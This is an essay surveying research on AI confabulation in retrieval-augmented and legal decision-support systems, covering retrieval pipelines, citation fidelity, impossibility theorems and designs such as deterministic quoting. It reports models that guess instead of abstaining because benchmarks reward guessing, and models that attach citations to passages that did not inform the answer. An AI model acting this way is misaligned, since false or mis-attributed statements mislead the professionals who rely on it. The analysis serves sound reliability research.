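# Can retrieval-grounded and decision-support AI be made structurally incapable of confabulation?

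## What the claim means and how a retrieval-grounded system works

In artificial intelligence, confabulation is fluent output that states something false or unsupported as fact. Most of the literature calls it hallucination. A chatbot confabulates when it cites a court decision that no court issued, or cites a real decision for a rule that the decision does not contain. The problem matters a great deal in both retrieval-grounded and decision-support systems. A retrieval-grounded system fetches documents for each question and has a language model answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A decision-support system gives a professional, such as a lawyer or a doctor, information or a recommendation to use in making a decision.

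For years, developers have made confabulation rarer with larger models, better training and better search. Some researchers and vendors go further and claim that the right architecture removes it. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) describes a component that checks each factual claim against a database before the user sees it and withholds whatever fails. The paper says such designs offer "guarantees that statistical methods cannot match". In law, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, 2025) calls retrieval itself the most robust "structural solution" available.

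A structural guarantee is a property that holds for every possible output because of how the system works, regardless of what the person or model involved produces. For example, a drop-down menu makes it impossible to misspell a country name in a form, because the form can't record anything that isn't on the menu. A spell-checker only makes misspellings rarer, and a falling error rate is not a structural guarantee because the system may still fail on the next question. The menu guarantees only the spelling, however, and someone can still pick the wrong country. Much of the disagreement about confabulation is over which property a design guarantees and which one its users believe it guarantees.

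Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a sensory experience without a stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for incorrect narrative detail that the speaker does not recognise as incorrect. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, makes a similar case to clinicians, and the US standards agency NIST chose "confabulation" for its 2024 list of generative AI risks. Other researchers have narrowed the word in contradictory ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in Nature, reserves it for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as a random seed. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for wrong answers that survive every rephrasing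 of the question. This distinction is useful for repairing a model, but it makes no difference to a lawyer with a false citation in a brief, so the broad sense, in which the two words are synonyms, is more practical for judging a finished system.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until its probabilities fit a very large body of existing text. To write an answer, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until the answer ends, without looking anything up.

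It works very well for whatever follows a pattern, such as spelling, grammar and the form of a legal citation (two parties, a volume, a reporter, a page and a year). Individual facts often follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of birthdays, because nothing in a person's name predicts the date. The researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, all in the requested format. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), argues that the first stage of training creates this tendency even when the training text contains no errors. Later stages reduce it, but the tests developers use to compare models mostly give no credit for "I don't know",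 so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the same tendency inside ten fairly small models. Just before each answer began, they compared the model's score for the most likely first token of a substantive answer with its score for the most likely first token of a reply such as "I don't know". On questions the model had no basis for answering, the substantive answer still scored higher 27% of the time on average (11% to 41% across models). Yet the same scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the models carried information about what they could not answer. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted later and often too weakly. Larger models may well do better, but the finding suggests why telling a model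 to answer only when sure influences its output without controlling it.

Researchers disagree about why language models confabulate. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the emphasis on scoring and blames the transformer, the design underlying most language models, because it has to produce some continuation whether or not the training text supports one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because the continuation can be "I don't know". On either account, today's models can confabulate when used alone, so any guarantee against it requires safeguards outside the model.

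### One question through the system

The system built around a language model usually includes retrieval. Suppose a landlord sent a tenant the list of deductions from a deposit two weeks after the legal deadline, and a lawyer asks whether the landlord may keep any of the money.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator collects statutes and court opinions and splits them into passages, often a few hundred characters long. This splitting can introduce the first error. Suppose one subsection of the statute makes landlords who miss the deadline forfeit the deposit, and a later one exempts landlords whose tenants left no forwarding address. If the split falls between them, the system stores the rule and its exception separately, with nothing to connect them. *StrucChunk* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of ordinary splitting in law, where provisions constantly refer to other provisions.

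The software next searches for relevant passages. It turns each passage, and then the question, into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, and fetches the passages nearest to the question. This method fails more easily on legal documents than on most others because they resemble each other so much. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) tested a collection of 362 documents with questions about non-disclosure agreements and found that more than 95% of the fetched passages came from the wrong document. They reduced such mismatches by attaching to every passage a summary of its parent document, about 150 characters long. Non-disclosure agreements are an extreme case because they are nearly identical apart from names and dates. But statutes borrow wording too, and a search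 on the deposit question could easily return a neighbouring state's rule.

A ranking step then orders the candidates and keeps only the top few, so the rest cannot inform the answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucination-Free?*, their audit of commercial legal research tools, that similarity of wording is a poor guide to legal authority because the applicable rule depends on the jurisdiction, the date and special conditions that a passage may not mention. For example, a 2009 opinion that discusses late deduction lists at length can outrank the one-line 2019 amendment that changed the rule.

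The software pastes the surviving passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, together with the question and usually an instruction to rely on the passages alone. The passages may concern the right subject but not contain the answer, and their presence seems to encourage the model to answer anyway. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models abstain less often with retrieved passages than without them, and that in many cases they answer wrongly when the passages are insufficient. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which tests systems on 100 questions about the criminal law of the Australian state of Victoria, found that poor retrieval can often trigger more hallucination. A passage can also be wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible false one, surrounded it with four passages that held no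 answer, and found that instructing small models to abstain was not an adequate defence.

The model still generates its answer token by token, but the retrieved passages are now part of the text it continues. They strongly shift the token probabilities but do not limit the output to what they contain. If the training text often states a general rule and one retrieved passage states the special rule that governs the case, the answer may still follow the general rule. Magesh and colleagues single out this risk in law.

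The last step is citation. In many systems the model also writes the citations, as numbered markers after each sentence. Readers naturally take a marker as a record of where the sentence came from, but the model generates it just as it generates the rest of the text. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reproduced a test devised by Wallat and colleagues. In their version, a model answered a question from five passages. They then copied four consecutive words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran it again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After the experimenters added four words from its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still among the passages.

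The citation moved in this way for between 9% and 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. These figures measure how a model of modest size responds to a planted lure, so they don't estimate how often citations are wrong in ordinary use. They do show that a citation can point to a passage that contributed nothing to the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes the reverse case, in which a model produces an answer from its training and then cites a document that happens to agree. That citation doesn't harm the reader, but it is correct partly by luck.

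### Four properties of a citation

Suppose the system replies that a landlord who misses the deadline forfeits the whole deposit, and cites *Harlow v. Denby*, a 2009 decision of the state's highest court, with the quotation "a landlord who is late keeps nothing". (The case is invented for illustration.) Four separate properties of that reply matter here.

Existence means that the cited source is real and is the one named. A citation to *Harlow v. Denby* fails this test if no court ever decided that case. Quotation fidelity means that the quoted words appear exactly in the source, so the citation fails if the case is real but the opinion doesn't contain those words. Support means that the source, read in context, backs the statement attached to it. An exact quotation can still lack support if it comes from the paragraph where the court sets out the tenant's argument before rejecting it. Correctness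 means that the statement is true, which in law means that it gives the rule now in force in the right jurisdiction. A statement that matches the court's holding exactly is still incorrect if the legislature has since reversed the decision.

Real tools have produced these subtler failures. When Magesh and colleagues asked one product for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it supplied a real case by a different judge. In another answer, a product stated the "undue burden" test for abortion laws and linked to a real decision that no court had overturned. But that decision described the test under *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled. An answer can also be correct when its cited source doesn't support it. One of their hypothetical answers correctly says that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda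 v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They count this as a hallucination, as they do any false statement, because the answer falsely implies that *Miranda* supports the claim.

The distinction between the four properties matters for guarantees because each requires a different kind of check. A lookup in a complete database can settle existence, and a comparison of two strings can settle quotation fidelity. Checking support requires reading the cited document, and checking correctness requires knowledge of the world outside it, including later events that may have made the document obsolete.

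An answer can have all four properties and still mislead. Suppose *Harlow* is real, accurately quoted, on point and good law, but the statute exempts landlords whose tenants left no forwarding address. If this tenant left none, every sentence of the reply is true, but the reply omits the exception that decides the case. The four properties do not rule out omissions because each applies only to what the text contains. Evaluations can miss omissions too. Magesh and colleagues coded as correct an answer that was accurate but did not fully address the question. A gate, meaning a component that checks each draft claim and blocks those that fail, might even cause an omission by removing a sentence about the exception that it cannot verify and leaving only the general rule.

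### Three versions of the claim

"Free of hallucination" can therefore be any of three promises:

1. No invented sources: every source that the system cites exists and is the one named.
2. No unsupported statements: the source attached to each statement backs it, read in context.
3. No false statements: everything that the system states is true.

A system that makes no unsupported statements also cites no invented sources, because a source that does not exist supports nothing. Its statements can still be false, since it repeats any errors or outdated rules in its sources. A system that stated only truths, meanwhile, might cite the wrong cases for them. The promise to cite no invented sources is by far the easiest to keep, but it is worth little on its own. Magesh and colleagues observe that a tool could keep it by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

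Ackermann and Emanuilov promise that their component will let through only factually accurate claims, but it checks only whether claims agree with a database. It can therefore guarantee that the database supports a claim, and can guarantee that the claim is true only so far as the database is true and up to date. Their evaluation also assumes, as a footnote acknowledges, that the software extracts claims perfectly from the model's text. The database, the claim extractor and the checker form the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

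### Abstention and coverage

A system that answers every question with "I don't know" keeps all three promises. Kalai and colleagues mention this model as a trivial case that makes no errors, but it is useless in practice. An error rate therefore means little without the coverage, the share of questions that the system answers.

Suppose two systems are each asked 100 questions. One answers 90 and gets 9 of them wrong, while a more cautious one answers 20 and gets 1 wrong. The cautious system has a lower error rate both per question (1% against 9%) and per answer (5% against 10%), but it gives only 19 correct answers, compared with 81 from the other. Real models also differ widely in how often they abstain. Khan and Bhuyan gave four models the same passages and the same instruction to reply "I don't know" when the passages fell short, and the models' abstention rates ranged from 15% to 52%.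 The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or whole answers. If every answer makes ten claims and one of them is false, the error rate is 10% by claim and 100% by answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) measures both.

Lower error usually comes with lower coverage, the share of questions a system answers. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions with a safeguard: the model produced two independent answers, compared them, and abstained if they disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. How much coverage is worth giving up depends on how serious an error is. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, then an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater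 than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 99 points, only when it is more than 99% likely. No finite penalty raises the threshold to certainty, so a system tuned in this way will still sometimes give a wrong answer.

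## What theorems rule out and what they permit

Several papers prove that hallucination is inevitable, and others prove that a system can avoid it. These results rarely contradict one another, because the papers define hallucination differently and make different assumptions about what the system has to do. Whether a theorem applies to a retrieval-grounded system depends mostly on whether it assumes the system may abstain and whether it assumes the system may consult anything besides its training data.

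### Systems that must answer everything

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat the truth as a function that assigns a correct output to every input. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning one that a program can calculate, and define hallucination as any output that differs from the correct one. They prove that for every computable model there is some computable truth function on which it hallucinates, however long it is trained.

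The proof uses diagonalization, a technique for constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. It puts all possible questions in order and considers the model at each stage of its training: before any examples, after one example, after two, and so on. It then chooses a true answer to the first question that differs from the untrained model's answer, a true answer to the second that differs from the answers of the first two stages, and so on. At every stage of training, the model is therefore wrong on every question from some point in the list onwards. A program can produce these true answers by running the model and picking a different answer, so the truth function is computable too.

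The argument applies to any computable system, whether or not it uses transformers or language. This includes a complete system with a search engine and a gate, which is a computable function once its database is fixed. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations and that outside aids such as retrieval are therefore indispensable. Retrieval does help, because documents carry information about the actual truth, but one could still construct another truth function on which the combined system fails. The theorem rules out a system that answers every computable question correctly, which a legal research tool doesn't need to do.

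The definition also counts abstention as failure. "I don't know" differs from the truth function's output whenever that function returns an answer, so a system that abstains on every hard question still hallucinates in this sense, though it tells the lawyer nothing false. Kalai and colleagues instead treat "I don't know" as a valid response, even when a model can't reliably compute the answer because it has to decrypt a message without the key.

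A model can give wrong answers to infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error in practice. Suppose users ask the first question on a list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from the twenty-first onwards then makes about one error per million queries. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that the probability of hallucination can become negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough and the algorithm is suitable. This is consistent with the theorem that a model must err on infinitely many inputs, because the probability of hallucination depends on how often those inputs occur.

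*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that this reassurance assumes that the training data represent the environment where the model will be used. The objection has some force in law, where a new statute can make an old answer wrong. Even where the assumption holds, a negligible error rate does not make a system structurally incapable of confabulation.

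### Facts that a model has seen once or never

Diagonalization shows that errors exist but not how common they are. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derive a minimum hallucination rate for arbitrary facts that no rule predicts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. Every plausible statement of this type is either a fact or a hallucination. They assume ideal training data, with no false statements and at most one such fact per document. They also assume that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and that, after training, every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true.

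The theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. The first stage of training pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for predicting text well.

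The main step of the proof borrows an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. The chance that the next document will contain a fact absent from the training data is close to the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much probability as real text does. But it cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, and since falsehoods are far more numerous, nearly all of that probability goes to them. With 99% probability over training sets, the result is:

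hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. Suppose a model learns from a million documents that each report one lunch, and 200,000 of those lunches appear only once. Suppose there are also a million possible false reports for every true one, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The bound is then 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.193. At least 19% of the lunches the model reports will be false, even though its training data contained no errors.

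The theorem's lower bound on hallucination falls as miscalibration rises, and in this example it disappears once miscalibration reaches 0.2. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and they point out that GPT-4's later training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration. They also see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training data, such as the titles of published articles. The same presumably holds for famous court decisions, but a trial court's unpublished order may appear once or never.

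Their most important remark for retrieval-grounded systems is about closed-domain hallucination, in which a model departs from a document the user supplied. They know of no clear statistical argument that this must happen. If a program can detect such departures by comparing the output with the document, it can discard those outputs.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show within the same framework that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination if a model sometimes goes beyond its training data. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to a statement it has not seen. At most *K* statements are facts, and all *U* unseen statements are equally likely to be among them, so the chance that a given unseen statement is true is at most *K*/*U*. With a thousand facts and a billion unseen statements, it is false with a probability of at least 99.9999%.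 More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model innovates, and only a model that never produces an unseen statement avoids hallucination entirely.

The apparent choice between parroting and confabulating depends on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. That assumption fails once a system reads a relevant document. If a retrieved opinion contains a holding that was not in the training data, that holding is far more likely to be real than a random alternative. Das and Srivastava accept that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination even while innovation persists.

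They also used 2,350 customer reviews to train very simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. The more new sentences a model produced, the more of its output human and AI judges rejected as not being a review. These models had nothing to check their sentences against, so we can infer little from the experiment about a system with a gate.

### Judging validity, abstaining and losing breadth

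Kalai and colleagues generalise the lower bound by comparing two tasks: producing a valid response and recognising one. They divide all plausible responses into valid ones, including "I don't know", and errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without any further training. It marks a response as valid if its own probability of generating that response exceeds 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. The theorem states that

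error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid responses and *δ* measures miscalibration at the threshold.

The proof adds up the generated errors that result from two kinds of misjudgment. When the model marks an error as valid, its probability of generating that error is above 1/*E*, so it produces the error more often than a random draw from all errors would. When it marks a valid response as an error, it gives that response very little probability. A calibrated model must still give low-probability responses about as much total probability as the training text does. Too few of those responses are valid to account for much of that total, so most of it goes to errors.

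A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test items therefore gives a wrong date at least 2 × 10% − 2/364, or about 19.5%, of the time. The theorem also yields a version of Kalai and Vempala's bound that covers prompts and abstentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis extends to models with search and retrieval. But a model with the right document in its prompt should misjudge fewer statements, which lowers the bound.

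"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a counterexample to the claim that every system must hallucinate. The system combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out well-formed sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The theorem doesn't force this system to make errors because it is badly calibrated. For example, if only 5% of the training responses are abstentions, a system that always abstains has a miscalibration *δ* of 0.95, which is enough to cancel the rest of the bound.

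This is the clearest proof that a system free of hallucination can exist, but the system covers only what its database contains, and its answers are true only if the database is. Because its questions are fixed in advance, it also avoids a problem that every research tool faces, which is matching a free-text question to the right entry. A tool that makes the wrong match may answer a question about a commercial lease incorrectly, with a real and accurately stated rule for residential leases.

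The loss of coverage has a parallel in a more abstract theory called language generation in the limit. Das and Srivastava recount that Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagined a learner that sees valid strings from an unknown language, one after another, and is never told which of its own attempts are wrong. Older results show that such a learner cannot always identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can reach a point after which everything it generates is new and valid.

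A learner may have to give up breadth to avoid errors. Suppose the unknown language consists of all multiples of some power of 2 (2, 4, 8 and so on), and the learner has seen 16, 48 and 80. It can safely continue with multiples of 16, because they belong to every candidate that fits the examples. But if the language is all even numbers, this leaves out most of it. Trying 18 would add breadth but risk an error. Kalai and colleagues summarise later work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

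A model can be trained to minimise hallucination if the training algorithm can query an outside judge, such as a person, about which outputs are valid. Kalai and colleagues cite an algorithm of this kind by Hanneke and colleagues, which needs a reasonable amount of data but too much computation to be practical. A legal database can serve as the judge for the claims it covers.

### Certifying support and certifying truth

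Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, studies how a model combines its internal signals into one answer. The 2026 revision contains three impossibility results, which each hold only under stated conditions despite the unqualified title, and a positive result about checking answers against evidence. In the impossibility results, hallucination means that the combined answer carries more confidence than the components behind it justify, so a hallucinated answer may well be true.

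One of these results, by Karpowicz, treats the components of a model as bidders in an auction, each with private knowledge and a stake in the answer. It looks for a mechanism, meaning a set of auction rules, with four properties. First, each component does best by reporting its knowledge honestly, whatever the others do. Second, the charges and credits for the components' influence add up to zero. Third, no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part. Fourth, the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows. No mechanism has all four if the knowledge is contested, which in the simplest case means that all the components share some relevant fact.

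The proof relies on a theorem from auction theory that requiring honest reports and the best answer fixes each component's charge, except for a part that does not depend on its own report. For two components that report *x* and *y*, these free parts add up to *a*(*y*) + *b*(*x*). For the account to balance, this sum must equal a quantity Ω(*x*, *y*) determined by the values of the possible answers. Let a report be 1 if the component reveals the shared fact and 0 if it withholds it. If Ω can be written as *a*(*y*) + *b*(*x*), then Ω(1,1) − Ω(1,0) − Ω(0,1) + Ω(0,0) equals zero. This expression is not zero for contested knowledge, so no choice of the free parts can balance the account.

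Karpowicz lists several conditions under which the impossibility result does not hold. For example, it does not hold if honesty has to be the best strategy only on average, or if a single available answer can express all the relevant truth.

The other two impossibility results depend on an accounting rule that Karpowicz states in advance. Suppose two equally weighted components assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the word that actually comes next, and the model averages them to 0.5. The rule takes the weighted average of the components' negative log probabilities, 0.916, and subtracts the negative logarithm of the averaged probability, 0.693, leaving a gap of 0.223. If both components had given that word the same probability, there would be no gap.

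A transformer adds scores instead of averaging probabilities, and under a similar rule its gap is always positive. In Karpowicz's example, a tiny transformer correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", yet the gap is 5.56. Counting two components as one changes the gap without changing any output, so the gap depends on how the components are counted and, as Karpowicz stresses, can't show whether an answer is false.

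The positive result is much more useful for retrieval-grounded systems. It starts with a body of authorised evidence, such as a set of retrieved documents, that someone selects without consulting the correct answer. The closure of that evidence is everything that follows from it by authorised steps of reasoning. An answer has support if all its claims lie in the closure. A program can decide whether this is so under two conditions:

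1. The answer makes a finite number of claims.
2. Some procedure can always determine whether a given claim belongs to the closure.

The program then checks the claims one by one. A checker that works for every possible answer must, in effect, be able to determine everything the evidence entails.

An answer can be true but unsupported by the documents, or supported but false. If the documents describe Australia's population and largest cities but not its government, a model that names Canberra as the capital is right, but its answer is unsupported. If a document says water boils at 100°C at every altitude, an answer that gives this figure for the summit of Everest is supported but false, because water boils there at about 70°C.

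No comparable procedure can certify that an answer is true from the model, the evidence and the answer alone, because all three could be identical in two worlds that differ only in the fact at issue. Karpowicz notes that internal signals can still predict errors on average. He also cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that automated hallucination detection is impossible if the detector learns only from correct examples, but becomes possible once experts supply labelled errors.

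The positive result's two conditions are easy to meet when checking whether citations exist, because an answer contains a finite number of citations and a finite index either lists each one or does not. They are much harder to meet when checking whether a source supports a claim in ordinary prose. The checker has to divide the prose into claims, and no known procedure decides in every case whether a passage of English entails a claim. Even in first-order logic, a standard formal language, no algorithm can always decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A developer can use a second language model as the judge, but that model will also make errors, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

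Law raises a further difficulty because legal exceptions regularly cancel conclusions. Karpowicz assumes that reasoning is monotone, meaning that new premises never cancel an earlier conclusion, and acknowledges that other kinds of reasoning need a more complex treatment. In the deposit example, the subsection on late lists implies that the landlord forfeits the money, but adding the subsection on missing forwarding addresses removes that implication. A designer could write every exception into the rule, but would first have to find them all.

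### Incentives or architecture

The theorems are also relevant to the dispute over why language models confabulate. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising wrong answers accordingly.

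Ackermann and Emanuilov reply in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better scoring cannot remove the cause. They argue that a transformer must continue the text and has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing. A low probability indicates only that a phrase is unusual, and even the model's abstentions are phrases it has learned to produce in certain contexts. As evidence, they cite their Licensing Oracle, an external checker that let no false answers through in their tests.

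That last point about abstention weakens their own case. If a transformer can learn to produce "I don't know", the need to produce some continuation doesn't force it to produce a false one. It would still have to learn when to abstain, but the claim that ignorance leaves no internal trace is too strong. Nguyen and colleagues found such a trace in the small models they examined, and Kalai and Vempala cite several earlier studies that detected hallucinations from a model's internal activity. These signals are imperfect, so using them could reduce errors but not guarantee their absence.

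The oracle experiment shows that an external check can stop false answers, but that would be true whatever produced them, so the experiment doesn't settle the cause either. Ackermann and Emanuilov add that the model kept giving false answers after prompting and fine-tuning had taught it about abstention. But brief fine-tuning is a much weaker intervention than the one Kalai and colleagues propose, which would change the tests that guide a model's whole development. A fair trial would compare two otherwise identical models, only one of which was penalized for wrong answers throughout its later training.

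The incentive account has gaps too. Kalai and colleagues prove that a test-taker who wants the highest score under right-or-wrong marking should never abstain. Whether this explains how real models behave is an empirical question about how developers train them, which the proof cannot settle. They also show that architecture matters, because an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two must get at least half the answers wrong on a simple test of "her mind" against "his mind", whatever its incentives. Their analysis of the first training stage applies to transformers and other designs, so it already includes a structural cause of error, though a statistical one. *Incentives or Ontology?* largely leaves out that part of the argument.

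The incentive account therefore explains more convincingly why models guess when they could abstain. Penalizing wrong answers would not eliminate errors, however, because under any finite penalty a model can still score best by answering when it is confident but not certain. Better incentives would still improve a gated system's coverage, because the gate would withhold fewer answers if the model drafted fewer false claims.

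### Which promises the theorems touch

All of these theorems are compatible with a guarantee that a system will cite no invented sources. The lower bounds of Kalai and Vempala, Das and Srivastava, and Kalai and colleagues apply to a model that writes citations from memory, and they are most worrying for obscure decisions that appear at most once in the training data. A system that looks up every citation in a finite index meets both of Karpowicz's conditions, and it can meet the guarantee if every entry in the index is real.

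A system could also, in principle, keep the promise to make no unsupported statements. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical obstacle to it, and Karpowicz shows under what conditions a program can enforce it. Those conditions are hard to meet for ordinary legal prose. Karpowicz's three impossibility results concern excess confidence. They don't bear directly on any of the promises, because an answer can be overconfident and still be supported and true.

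The theorems restrict the promise to make no false statements more than any other. Xu and colleagues rule it out for a system that must answer every computable question, while Suzuki and colleagues show only that false statements can become rare. The results on breadth suggest that a model without outside feedback can avoid false statements only by giving up some of the valid statements it could make. The lookup system of Kalai and colleagues makes no false statements, but only for a fixed list of questions and only as long as its database is true. Karpowicz's distinction between support and truth explains why no check against the same database could remove the second condition.

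## Designs that guarantee something by construction

Some designs make a particular kind of error impossible, and this can be shown by deduction. For example, one can show that a drop-down menu cannot misspell a country by reading its code and the list behind it, and testing it on a thousand users would add little. But the deduction rules out only that kind of error, and it holds only if every component it relies on works.

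### The case for retrieving before citing

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang argues that a model working from memory is unsuited to legal citation because training, like video compression, loses details that no prompt can recover. A viewer of a compressed video can see a car in the distance but can't read its licence plate. Similarly, a model may correctly state the "minimum contacts" test, which decides whether a court has power over an out-of-state defendant, but be unable to trace it reliably to *International Shoe*, the 1945 Supreme Court decision that established it.

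Retrieval separates knowledge from reasoning, so the database holds the documents and the model only has to read them. The prompt tells the model to use only the retrieved excerpts and to say so if they don't contain the answer. Zhang concludes that every sentence must either rest on specific evidence or be an "I don't know", and that "reliability is baked into the architecture". Users can trace an answer to its source, and even a refusal is more useful than an answer nobody can trace. Zhang says that Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, for example, avoids the possibility of hallucination by drawing on a closed set of verified case law.

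Some legal AI developers want a stricter rule. In Legal Futures' *Qanooni AI*, an article supplied by the vendor, co-founder Ziyaad Ahmed says that a tool which leaves lawyers to catch invented citations "has simply moved the risk onto the reviewer". He wants a citation to appear only after the system has retrieved and verified the source, with the passage and a link open to inspection. If the system finds no source, it should report that. Vaquill, another developer, adds in *How to Verify an AI's Citations in Code, Not With Another Model* that ordinary code should do the verifying wherever it can. Code can settle whether a quotation appears in a passage, while a second model's answer would be uncertain.

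These arguments are right that retrieval supplies a text to compare the answer with, which every guarantee needs. But retrieval doesn't compare them, and the instruction Zhang relies on only influences the model. Zhang also says that the model will hallucinate if no document is similar enough to the question, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system would stop and report a lack of data. Zhang also concedes that a system can accurately summarize the wrong document (a "Grounded Hallucination"), that splitting documents can break up an argument, and that lawyers must still verify the output.

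Ahmed's rule is more promising because code can enforce it, provided that "verified" means existence and quotation fidelity and not support.

### Showing and quoting passages unaltered

The simplest design shows the user exact stored passages and generates no text. *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* presents software of this kind. Every word on the screen comes from the database, provided that the stored text is accurate and the display code works. A language model may help choose the passages, but the guarantee does not depend on it, because even a bad choice returns stored text. The passages may still be irrelevant, outdated or incomplete, and the user has to work out the answer from them.

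Quotation by pointer keeps the written answer but takes the quotations out of the model's hands. Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a version that his team at the company Invetech developed for healthcare:

1. The software splits the documents into short passages, preferably paragraphs, and gives each one a unique reference.
2. It retrieves passages for the question and passes them to the model with their references.
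3. The model writes its commentary and marks each quotation with a reference.
4. Ordinary code discards whatever quoted text the model wrote, looks up the reference, and inserts the stored passage in a blue box.
5. If the reference matches nothing, the code treats the quotation as invalid.

Text in the blue box never passes through the model, so the model cannot change it. The guarantee still depends on the stored passages, the lookup and the display, and each reference must be unique. Yeung warns that uniqueness can be difficult to ensure when two documents share a name or the collection holds several revisions of one document. A mixed-up reference could display the exact words of a repealed guideline under the name of the current one.

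Yeung's team compared the design with an ordinary retrieval system on 60 questions. No hallucinations appeared in the blue boxes. The test alone is weak evidence that none can appear there, since a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 55% chance of answering 60 questions without an error. The code is much better evidence. Outside the boxes, the hallucination rate fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven answers to one. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of about one answer. The design doesn't guarantee either improvement, and the sample is too small to show how large they would be elsewhere. Willison (2024) notes in *7th May 2024* that the model may still choose misleading quotations or add invented details around them.

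Developers can now get quotation by pointer as a standard feature. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation for its Claude models, the software splits supplied documents into sentences, the model outputs citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each citation into the cited text and its location. As of May 2026, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

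The guarantee covers only the citations that appear, and some claims may have none. Anthropic advises developers who ask the model to extract several fields from a document to check that each field has a value and a citation, because the interface doesn't guarantee either. The guarantee also doesn't establish that the supplied documents are genuine. If a user uploads a brief containing a fabricated opinion, the feature can quote that opinion word for word and give its exact location.

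### Restricting citations to a list of real ones

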